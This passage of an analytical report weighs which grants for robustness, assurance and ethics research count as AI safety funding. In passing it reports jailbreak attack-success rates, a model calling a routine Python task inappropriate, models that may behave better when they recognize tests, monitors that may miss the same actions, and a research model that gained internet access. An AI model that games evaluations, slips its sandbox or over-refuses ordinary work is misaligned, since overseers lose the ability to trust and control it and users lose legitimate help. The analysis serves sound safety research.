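| General work on encryption, enclaves or federated learning | Only if it tackles a specific obstacle to one of the uses that count, such as enclaves too small for frontier models |

Attacks that extract training data from frontier models need a separate rule, since they study how such models fail.

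Whether privacy-preserving machine learning bears on catastrophic risk depends on what it is used for. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $10.9 million for OpenMined to apply its PySyft software and secure enclaves to evaluations of frontier models, and filed the grant under risks from advanced AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. That grant counts, but one to help hospitals pool their records with the same software wouldn't. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of AI developers and data owners, and its spending would count to the extent that it goes to evaluating frontier models. Most of ELSA's privacy research probably belongs in the table's first row, given the applications it planned.

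## Does robustness research on narrow models carry over to advanced AI?

Robustness is a more obvious safety concern than fairness or privacy, because a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions can injure people. It has also typically received more money. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that from 2018 to 2022, about 6% of the AI funding from NSF's computing directorate went to robustness, compared with about 2% each for interpretability and fairness. But a lot of robustness research has used image classifiers and other narrow models, so its effect on catastrophic risk depends on how much of it also works for general-purpose systems.

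### Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Snow on a stop sign is an example of distribution shift, where the world differs from a system's training data. Misleading stickers come from an adversary, who searches for inputs that make the system fail. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an adversary could often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing.

Deliberately chosen changes to an input can do far more damage than random changes of the same size. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of a picture's 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the picture a stop sign if the total is above zero. One picture of a stop sign scores 3. Random noise that raises or lowers each pixel by 0.05 mostly cancels out, typically moving the score by 0.05. An adversary can instead change every pixel by 0.05 in whichever direction lowers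 the score. Each change lowers it by only 0.0005, but together they lower it by 5, to −2, and the classifier no longer labels the picture a stop sign, although a person would still see one.

Adversarial training, the standard defense, treats this as a worst-case optimization:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is a training picture, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. The change to the picture, δ, must stay within a limit such as 0.05 per pixel. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part of the formula finds the most harmful change to each picture, and the outer part chooses weights that minimize the average (E) of these worst-case losses. In practice, developers alternate between attacking the current model and training it to label the altered pictures correctly. If the stop sign classifier ended up relying on only 1,000 pixels,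 each with a weight of 0.02 or −0.02, the same adversary could lower its score by at most 1.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

In its call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on the safety of systems that contain machine learning. Its philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, could observe the review of proposals, but NSF chose the winners. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, equal to a quarter of the planned total, and filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. Anyone who adds philanthropic grants to government spending could easily count this $5 million twice.

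One commenter on *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum post announcing the program, compared the $20 million to a year of global spending on AI safety, based on an estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. That comparison assumes that all of the $20 million counts as AI safety spending.

Applicants to the NSF program had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system and when it would hold, then support this with proofs or rigorous experiments. NSF wanted methods that would apply to state-of-the-art systems and to more than one problem. Its list of failures to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers worry about. But NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so the program covered only part of what people usually mean by robustness.

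In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison set out to design algorithms that detect data unlike what a system normally handles. A University of Virginia project looks for rare but realistic traffic situations in which driving software fails, then improves the software to prevent a repeat. This resembles adversarial training, except that the failures come from rare traffic situations instead of an attacker. A Harvard project seeks mathematical assurances that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT won't stray from their intended behavior.

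Only the Harvard project and one at UCLA and the University of Illinois, on AI that generates sequences, are clearly about generative models. If all 11 projects had received equal amounts, those two would together account for about $2 million. Most of the program's researchers came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled machinery, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for them and other AI safety researchers. NSF has since archived the program, though CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled machinery, lists second-round funding that runs until September 2027.

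### From image classifiers to language models

The best evidence that robustness research carries over is that researchers now defend language models with the same kind of worst-case optimization. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain that the goal has changed from keeping an image classifier's label the same when someone alters the picture to keeping a language model from giving harmful answers whatever the prompt. The loss therefore compares how likely the model is to give a harmful answer with how likely it is to refuse.

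Text creates another difficulty because nobody can change a word by 1%. But a language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. Researchers can change those numbers by any amount and search for the most harmful change, much as they would with pixels.

Adversarial training of this kind still left models vulnerable to simple rewordings and translations of harmful requests. It protected them against small changes to each training prompt, but the training prompts were not varied enough. Hu and colleagues therefore used another language model to write many different prompts that could lead to each harmful answer, and applied the worst-case changes to those. Their method, distributional adversarial training, addresses distribution shift and adversaries together.

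*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a method meant to teach models to recover after starting to give a harmful answer. The model responds to an altered request, while a frozen copy of it sees the original request, which the copy would normally refuse. Training then moves the model's probabilities for each next word toward the copy's, even partway through a harmful answer.

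They compared the two methods on 100 harmful requests and on 250 harmless ones that superficially resemble harmful ones. In this table, an attack succeeds if at least one of several kinds of attack gets a harmful answer:

| Model and added defense | Attacks succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distributional adversarial training | 44% | 50% |
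| Qwen2.5-14B, adversarial self-distillation | 14% | 31% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 100% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B, distributional adversarial training | 47% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B, adversarial self-distillation | 8% | 44% |

The defenses work, but they make the models much less useful. Ending a Python process is an everyday programming task, but one Qwen model called it inappropriate before explaining how to do it. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score in the middle column, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more often overall. More refusals can't explain all of it, because Llama resisted far more attacks with the newer method than with the older one, while answering slightly more harmless requests.

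*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) described retraining language models for this purpose as computationally infeasible. That is no longer true for models of this size. But both models are small and were already old when these papers came out, so a gap remains between them and frontier models.

### Where the methods don't fit

The *Position* paper subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress" is much less optimistic. It argues that researchers have made slow progress even on defending against small changes to images, and that the corresponding problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image classifier's label is right or wrong, and a limit of 0.05 per pixel defines exactly which changes an attacker may make. No similar limit applies to what someone can type into a chatbot, and people may disagree about whether its answer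 is harmful.

The limit is artificial even for images. *Science of Safe AI* says that practical problems come from rain, fog and objects that people have altered. Fog can change most pixels by far more than 0.05, so a proof that covers only smaller changes provides no assurance in fog. Such a proof is even less relevant to an AI agent deciding whether to follow instructions in a suspicious email. A grant to raise the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 might produce good mathematics but not help anyone oversee such an agent.

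An older forum post co-written by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks defends work on images on the grounds that attacks on image models were the strongest available, so defending against them was good practice for dealing with powerful optimizers. Such an optimizer could be an AI system. A model trained to maximize another model's score may find flaws in the scoring model, just as an adversary finds vulnerable pixels. On this argument, alignment includes building robust scoring models and robust monitors for destructive behavior. The post also lists the objection that little knowledge seemed to pass between image and text research. The defenses from 2026 have weakened that objection, though they required large changes to the original method.

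Some people doubt that governments need to pay for this research. Critch, who gave research on unfamiliar inputs 1/10 for helpfulness, expected that it would never be neglected, because companies need reliable products. *Science of Safe AI* takes nearly the opposite view, that industry gives safety less priority because it is hard to make money from it. They may be describing different failures. A delivery company will pay to stop its drones from crashing every week, but customers are unlikely to reward it for preventing a very rare disaster that mostly harms other people. This disagreement is about whether public money adds anything. A grant that duplicates a company's safety research still counts as funding for safety research, even though it may be a waste.

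### When an agent competently pursues the wrong goal

A system can also cope well with new conditions while pursuing the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only thing that earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still navigated competently to the end of the level but often missed the coin.

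Ordinary robustness scores can miss this failure. If testers used new levels, blurred graphics or faster enemies but kept the coin at the end, an agent that had learned to get coins could score the same as one that had learned to run to the right. Making the second agent more robust would only make it better at reaching the end of the level, even when the coin was elsewhere.

More varied training helps. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere. But the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position. Developers of a more complicated system may not know which feature of the training data stands in for the real goal.

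Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find the revealing cases automatically. In one of their examples, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in only one maze in 1,000, and finding it earns one point. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points per maze on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. The alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret:

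min_π max_m [ V*(m) − V(π, m) ]

Here π is the mouse's policy, or how it chooses actions, and V(π, m) is its expected reward in maze m. V*(m) is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve in that maze, and the regret is V*(m) − V(π, m). A program that chooses mazes with high regret will move the cheese away from the corner, because the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible reward in those mazes. If the program just looked for low rewards, it might choose mazes where no mouse could reach the cheese, which would teach the mouse nothing.

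Training an agent to minimize its worst-case regret applies the idea behind adversarial training to goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy close to the minimum worst-case regret avoids goal misgeneralization in any mix of the mazes available for training. In simple grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods did better than standard training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

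The proof assumes that developers can train the agent in the revealing situations and reliably reward the right behavior there. Both assumptions are doubtful for frontier models, which often recognize tests and may do work that developers can't reliably judge.

### How similar will future systems be?

The case for counting robustness research under the narrow definition assumes that future systems will still be neural networks trained on limited examples, and that they will still fail where those examples leave gaps. Experience so far supports a modest version of this assumption. The worst-case formula was still useful when researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, but they had to redefine what counted as a failure and which attacks were possible.

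Grants for work on general-purpose models therefore have the strongest claim to count as AI safety research, particularly if the work is meant to prevent dangerous misuse or to make scoring models and monitors harder to fool. The case for them assumes only that the next models will resemble today's. Examples include the Harvard project and ELSA's work on attacks against language models.

Research on goal misgeneralization also has a strong claim to count as AI safety research, even when it uses small games, because the failure gets more dangerous as systems become more competent. That claim depends on a bigger assumption, that agents in mazes and frontier models learn wrong goals for similar reasons. The Wisconsin project would count if its methods could recognize when a general-purpose model faces an unfamiliar situation, which is hard because users constantly ask chatbots new questions.

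The Virginia project on driving software and TRAILS's drone project shouldn't count as AI safety research unless there is a specific reason to expect their methods to work on much more general systems. Someone who expects advanced AI to be designed very differently from today's neural networks should be even stricter, and might also exclude some of the research on language models.

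## Is safety assurance for cars, aircraft and medical devices AI safety research?

Safety assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence about whether a whole system is safe enough to use. It is needed for cars because driving software that handles rare traffic situations well may still be too dangerous for public roads. Engineers did this work for aircraft and nuclear plants long before either contained any AI. People who define AI safety as a branch of safety engineering will count assurance of AI systems as AI safety research. The narrow definition seems to exclude it, because a robotaxi can't cause a global catastrophe. But AI companies have started to use assurance methods for their most powerful models, so some of this research may matter for advanced AI.

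### Assuring one function of a driverless car

Suppose a company wants its driverless taxis to handle lane closures on freeways, where people may be working behind a row of cones.

The driverless taxi's engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the function could hurt someone. The worst is that the car drives into the closed lane at full speed. Under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate a hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in situations where it could arise, and how hard it would be for anyone to avoid the harm. Hitting a worker at freeway speed gets the worst rating for injury, and also for avoidability because the taxi has no driver to brake. The overall rating runs from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. This hazard gets a C if the taxi spends 1% to 10% of its time near lane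 closures, and a D if it spends more than 10%.

The engineers then turn the hazard into testable requirements. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 29 meters per second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 4 meters per second every second, it travels about 15 meters before it brakes and 105 meters while braking to a stop, so it must recognize a closure from at least 120 meters away.

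The company also defines an operating domain, the conditions in which it claims the car is safe, such as mapped freeways without snow or thick fog. If fog cuts visibility to 80 meters, the car can't meet the 120-meter requirement at full speed, so it has to slow down or leave the freeway. Limiting the domain makes the analysis manageable, because engineers don't have to work out how the car could handle snow safely if it never drives in snow.

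To test whether a self-driving car handles freeway closures safely, engineers simulate thousands of cone layouts, run tests on a closed track, disable sensors on purpose, and supervise the car on real freeways. They use this evidence in a safety case to support the claim that the risk is acceptable. They might argue that the car detects closures in time, stops when it can't interpret the road ahead, and detects its own faults. A reviewer can challenge any step, for instance by pointing out that no simulation included a closure at night with half the cones knocked over.

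### The standards

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera. A car can also hit a worker when every part works as designed, because its software mistook the cones for litter, and ISO 21448 covers hazards of that kind. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, without prescribing a design or a particular test. Aviation and medicine have their own schemes:

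| Standard or scheme | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles without a malfunction | First edition, 2022 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 |
| EU aviation regulator's guidance on AI | Machine learning in aviation | Formal proposal, November 2025 |
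| US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on planned changes | Updates to medical devices that use AI | Final guidance, December 2024 |

Developers keep retraining the models in medical devices, a problem that older devices rarely had. The medical guidance addresses this by letting a manufacturer get advance approval for specified changes if it also specifies the tests that each new version must pass. The European aviation proposal uses the phrase "AI trustworthiness", so a grant for certifying aircraft software could easily appear under trustworthy AI.

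### Why test driving isn't enough

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles, which is slightly better than the average for American drivers. If deaths happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

To rule out a rate of one per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, the company must drive so far that a car that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

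e^(−n/100,000,000) ≤ 0.05

n ≥ 100,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 300,000,000

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years to cover the required distance. A single death along the way would raise that distance to about 474 million miles. If the company changes the software, the miles already driven are evidence about a system it no longer uses.

For large aircraft, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one plane flying nonstop.

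Engineers get around this by arguing from the design. Two braking systems that each fail on one trip in 10,000 will both fail on one trip in 100 million if their failures are independent. Testing each system for 30,000 trips is feasible. The difficult part is showing that no common cause, such as a shared power supply, would make both fail together.

### Waymo's record

The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 0.67 such crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, or 841 fewer in total. The reduction for crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95%.

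These are Waymo's own figures, but it bases them on crash reports that regulators require and publishes the data for others to check. In 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found a large reduction in crashes. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

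Injuries are common enough for this kind of comparison, but deaths are too rare. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. Even 271.3 million miles without a death would only rule out rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, and Waymo has driven its miles with many versions of its software.

The 82% figure also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven much less. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways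 from November 11 because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides in all its markets, its second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The ban is consistent with the crash record, which is strong evidence about city streets but almost none about lane closures on freeways. An injury count also leaves out cars that drive into a work zone without hitting anyone. The regulator acted on the hazard before it had hurt anyone, and could remove freeways from the operating domain while leaving the city service alone.

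Waymo uses the crash record as a check after the fact. It decides whether new software is safe enough by making a safety case, which breaks down the possible hazards and sets acceptance criteria for them. The incursions suggest a gap in either the criteria or the evidence for construction zones.

### Who pays for assurance research

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York was a £12 million effort, started in 2018, to work out how to assure and regulate robots and autonomous systems. One of its products is AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine learning component. It covers the steps from safety requirements through the choice of training data to testing and deployment. For the lane closure function, engineers would have to show that the training images included enough closures at night and in the rain. Ibrahim Habli,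 who co-wrote the "concept creep" paper, helped to develop AMLAS. Most of the program's money came from a charity, the Lloyd's Register Foundation, so a total for government spending shouldn't include the £12 million, however AI safety research is defined.

The UK AI Safety Institute's government-funded systemic safety grants have a different aim. UK AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, written for applicants, links the program to engineers' research on making systems and infrastructure safer, but excludes projects aimed at improving an AI model itself. An applicant interested in transportation could study whether growing use of AI makes several transport systems more likely to fail at the same time. Certifying one model of car would not serve the program's aim. The guidance also includes work on monitoring AI agents and on how they interact with one another, which is much closer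 to what the narrow definition covers.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Safety cases spread through high-hazard industries after disasters. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues proposed them for advanced AI and described four kinds of argument a developer could make. The developer could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that the controls around it would prevent one. If neither is true, the developer could argue that the model won't do harm even though it could, or rely on the judgment of AI advisers shown to be trustworthy.

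The UK institute's researchers helped work out how the first kind of argument would apply to cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, designs test tasks for each, and shows that the model fails them even when skilled people try to make it perform as well as it can. As with the lane closure, the steps are to identify hazards, set requirements, and then gather evidence. A reviewer could object that the list is incomplete or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

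OpenAI has since adopted the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. AI developers would need this documentation earlier in development than carmakers do, because an AI agent can do damage during training. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

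According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the September guidelines require a safety case that covers training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

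The dissent report addresses a known weakness of safety cases. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and missed the hazard that destroyed it. A paid critic makes such mistakes less likely, but OpenAI's critic and the leaders with vetoes all work for the company whose product they are judging.

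### What doesn't carry over

A lane-closure function has one job, whereas people use a frontier model for anything they can type, and an agent may have access to email, code and money. Developers can impose a boundary by running the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, which is probably the closest a frontier model can come to having an operating domain. Unlike a car, though, a model may look for ways out. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days because a research model had gained limited internet access.

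Listing the hazards of an AI system is also difficult. Engineers have a century of car crashes to learn from, and they know how cameras and brakes fail. OpenAI cites the "emergent complexity" of each new level of capability as a reason why safety cases for AI are hard. ISO 21448 helps somewhat, because it directs engineers to search for unknown dangerous situations and keep reducing their number. But this search works best when new situations resemble old ones, and a more capable model may fail in ways that were impossible for its predecessor.

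Testing AI agents has a different weakness from testing cars. To show that an agent does something disastrous on fewer than one task in a million, a developer needs about 3 million runs without a disaster, which could take far less time than driving 300 million miles. But this calculation assumes that the failure rate is the same in testing and in use. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the measured rate will be too low, and more runs won't correct it.

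Engineers have already dealt with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. In 2015, US regulators announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. AI developers can likewise monitor their systems in real use, but this only helps with failures mild enough that developers can learn from them afterwards.

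Safety arguments that rely on independent safeguards are also weaker for AI. Suppose one AI model monitors another, and each misses one dangerous action in 10,000. If both learned from similar data, the developer can't multiply the two rates to estimate how often both will miss, because they may miss the same actions. Two brakes that share a power supply can fail together for a similar reason.

### What to count

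The broad definition covers all of this research, including a grant to certify a single insulin pump. The narrow one should exclude assurance of a particular car, aircraft or medical device. Such work can save many lives, but its results are largely facts about that product, and its safety argument depends on a defined operating domain, which a frontier model doesn't have.

OpenAI's safety cases wouldn't exist without decades of work in other industries, but that doesn't make the earlier work AI safety research. By the same reasoning, research on oil platforms would count too. This history is a good reason for AI developers to hire safety engineers, but a funder can learn little from it about how much the next grant for driverless cars will help make frontier models safer.

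Research on assurance methods should count when it addresses an obstacle to making a safety case for highly capable AI. Examples are how to argue from an incomplete list of hazards, how to tell whether two monitors fail independently, and how much confidence to place in tests that the system may recognize. AMLAS doesn't qualify in its original form because it starts from safety requirements derived from analyzing a known system. The safety case structure that Habli and colleagues at York published in 2025 is a much stronger candidate because they intended it for frontier models as well as narrow systems. A grant panel could ask applicants which claim about a frontier model their method would help support or refute. If an applicant can only name a claim about how a car handles lane closures, the panel should classify the work as road safety research, which is still valuable.

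## Should research on ethics, law and society be counted?

A safety case for a frontier model prevents harm only if someone has the power to reject it, and engineers can't settle who should have that power. Lawyers, political scientists and ethicists study such questions, often with money that funders reserve for research on a technology's ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI). This kind of funding began in genetics, where it received a fixed share of the budget, though its influence on the science was uncertain.

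### The Human Genome Project's set-aside

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was the first US federal research program to spend part of its budget on studying its own effects. Its planners had reason to worry about how people would use genetic information, because eugenics had led to forced sterilization in the US and had inspired atrocities in Nazi Germany. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the National Institutes of Health gave 3% of its genome budget to grants for this research at first and 5% from 1991. Congress made 5% the legal minimum there in 1993. The Department of Energy, the other main American funder, gave 3% after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing for having set nothing aside.

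That minimum stayed in place after the project ended. ELSI funding there grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

At a 1991 workshop on the program's priorities, participants asked how to stop employers and insurers from discriminating against people because of their genes. Congress passed a law against this in 2008, and Dolan and colleagues count it among the results of ELSI research. They also say that ELSI findings informed a report that became evidence in the Supreme Court case that Myriad Genetics lost over its gene patents. Other results include better consent forms and rules for sharing genomic data. Dolan works at a center that the ELSI program funds, and laws and rulings have many causes, so the research may have contributed less to these successes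 than Dolan and colleagues suggest.

Critics said the program ran alongside the science but did not influence its direction. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired its working group, reported that James Watson, the genome project's first director, had said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews resigned in 1996, accusing Watson's successor of interfering with the group's budget and positions, and the group had disbanded by 1997. Her temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, called the 95-to-5 split absurd and suggested "50:50". In 2005, the program's own advisers listed integration with genome research as a persistent challenge.

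The criticism is mostly fair. ELSI researchers changed how scientists treat volunteers and data, but had little visible effect on what scientists chose to study. They had more success with legislators and courts. Laws can make a technology safer without redirecting the research, so having little effect on scientists' choice of topics is not a serious failing.

### ELSI money for AI

*An ELSI for AI* (Nelson, 2025) proposed copying the genome model. US law already includes a weaker version, which requires some federal AI institutes to address AI's ethical and safety implications. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, this duty applies only to institutes devoted to one sector, such as farming or education, and only to the use of AI "in that sector". Institutes for cross-cutting problems such as trustworthiness are exempt, so the duty probably doesn't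 cover TRAILS. NSTC's summary omits this distinction, which makes the duty look broader than it is.

The law sets no minimum share either. If the genome program's 5% had applied to all the institutes, it would have come to about $3.5 million in 2024. An agriculture institute could meet the actual requirement by spending much less, for instance on a study of how its software affects farmworkers.

NSF's program for the responsible design, development and deployment of technologies (ReDDDoT) was a separate fund for such work. NSF launched it as a $16 million collaboration with five philanthropic funders. According to NSF, the first round gave more than $18 million to 44 teams: 21 planning grants of up to $300,000, nine workshops of up to $75,000 and 14 larger awards of up to $1.5 million. The 14 larger awards cover only eight projects, because NSF lists each partner in a collaboration separately.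 Some of the 44 awards aren't about AI, including one for managing human waste and another for removing phosphorus.

NSF's ReDDDoT program had a second call for proposals open from April 3 to July 8, 2025, according to the University of Utah's *NSF Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)*. NSF's own ReDDDoT page now lists the funding opportunity as archived.

Britain's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, treated social research as part of safety. Its systemic safety grants are worth up to £200,000 each. The first phase had £4 million of a planned £8.5 million, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. More than 300 teams applied and 20 won, as the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports.

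In an example about misinformation, UK AISI told applicants that training a model to make fewer factual errors was out of scope, but finding ways to build users' trust in legitimate content was eligible. The institute reasons that harm depends on a model's surroundings as well as on the model. Its evaluators test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, while a systemic project might study how well a power grid would withstand one. The winners include projects on AI in judicial decisions and language models in clinics, but also technical work on certifying AI agents that operate computers, so the whole £4 million should not be counted as ELSI research.

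### Laws and incentives

Suppose a company's testers find that its new model gives substantial help with biological weapons. Delaying the release would cost $1 billion, a rival is about to release a similar model, and no regulator can block either release. A more accurate test wouldn't change the company's decision, because the company already believes the result. A law that made it pay for the damage might change the decision, and so might a regulator with the power to block both releases. Research on how to write such laws could therefore prevent a catastrophe without any technical advance.

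This is the best argument for counting some ELSI research under the narrow definition. It is more specific than Critch's claim that accountability research helps the public make demands of AI developers, because it starts from a decision about a dangerous system. One of the British grants, to Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham, fits the argument well. It funded work on how to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them, which a government could use after a frontier model caused serious damage.

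### Can smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

By another argument, much more of the field would count as AI safety research. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

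Electricity grids are an example of how this could work. Suppose three power lines each carry 60 megawatts and can carry up to 100. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and the power stays on. Now suppose demand has risen to 70 megawatts per line. The same failure pushes each remaining line to 105, and both fail too. Someone who investigated only the first broken line would miss the growth in demand that made the blackout possible.

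Kasirzadeh applies this reasoning to a fictional 2040 in which personalized propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Each problem makes the others harder to fix. For example, a government that nobody trusts will struggle to manage mass unemployment.

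Existential risk researchers, as well as their critics, have described slow catastrophes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites a 2002 taxonomy by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that included the slow erosion of humanity's core values. Bostrom noted that choices made long before the final catastrophe could determine whether it happened.

Kasirzadeh shows that catastrophe by accumulation is possible, but not how likely it is. The 2040 scenario also depends partly on engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids, which the narrow definition already covers. Societies repair a lot of damage between shocks, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges this by including local recoveries in a diagram of the process. Kasirzadeh doesn't specify where the critical thresholds are, and without some idea of them, a funder can't tell whether a project on deepfakes makes collapse less likely or reduces a harm that society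 would have absorbed anyway.

Other papers have extended the accumulation argument. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses it to bring research on jobs and shared prosperity into AI safety. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies similar reasoning to everyday conversations with AI, while conceding that the history of social media is a guide rather than proof. If every harm that might weaken society qualified, the narrow definition would become almost as broad as the broad one, but Kasirzadeh says in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications. The argument therefore supports counting research on how harms combine, such as whether one AI failure could disrupt banks and hospitals together. It gives much weaker support for counting a study of one harm in one place.

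### The case for leaving ELSI research out

Much ELSI research is about present practice in a single sector. A hospital that learns how its doctors misuse a language model can write better rules for them, but those rules won't restrain an AI company. Nelson's proposal opens with present harms, including a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. These harms are good reasons to fund ELSI research, but they don't show that it addresses catastrophic risk.

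Counting ELSI research can also hide how little funders spend on technical problems. A total that combined ReDDDoT's $18 million with the $10.9 million from the first round of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program would be more than 60% ReDDDoT money.

But a total that leaves out all ELSI research has a similar fault. It can't show whether governments are neglecting the laws and institutions that would make companies use the technical results.

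### Would the findings change anyone's decisions?

A funder could sort these grants by asking whether the findings would change what developers or governments do about severe risks. An applicant would name a decision, who makes it, and two possible findings that would support different choices. The applicant would need to name two because a project whose conclusion is fixed in advance can't inform the decision.

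Texas A&M University's ReDDDoT workshop on AI and biosecurity clearly counts, because it covers technologies and policy options for reducing risks that include severe misuse. Participants might conclude that companies selling synthetic DNA should have to screen their orders, or that existing checks are good enough. A government could act on either conclusion. The workshop also covers the opportunities AI offers in biology, but the grant is at most $75,000, which is too small to justify working out what share to exclude.

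The University of California, Santa Cruz received a planning grant to work with people who stutter on how speech AI treats them. The results could make voice software much more useful to them but are unlikely to change how anyone handles a severe risk, so the grant shouldn't count under the narrow definition.

A British grant to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, is harder to classify. It funds a project on AI-generated disinformation during security incidents and how to reduce the risk of public disorder. The findings could well change what a government does in the hours after a terrorist attack, but riots can kill people without threatening a whole society. Someone who fully accepts the accumulation argument would count the project, since manipulation is part of Kasirzadeh's scenario. Anyone else should leave it out of a narrow total unless the researchers also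 study much larger emergencies, such as a pandemic in which false reports stop people from following instructions.

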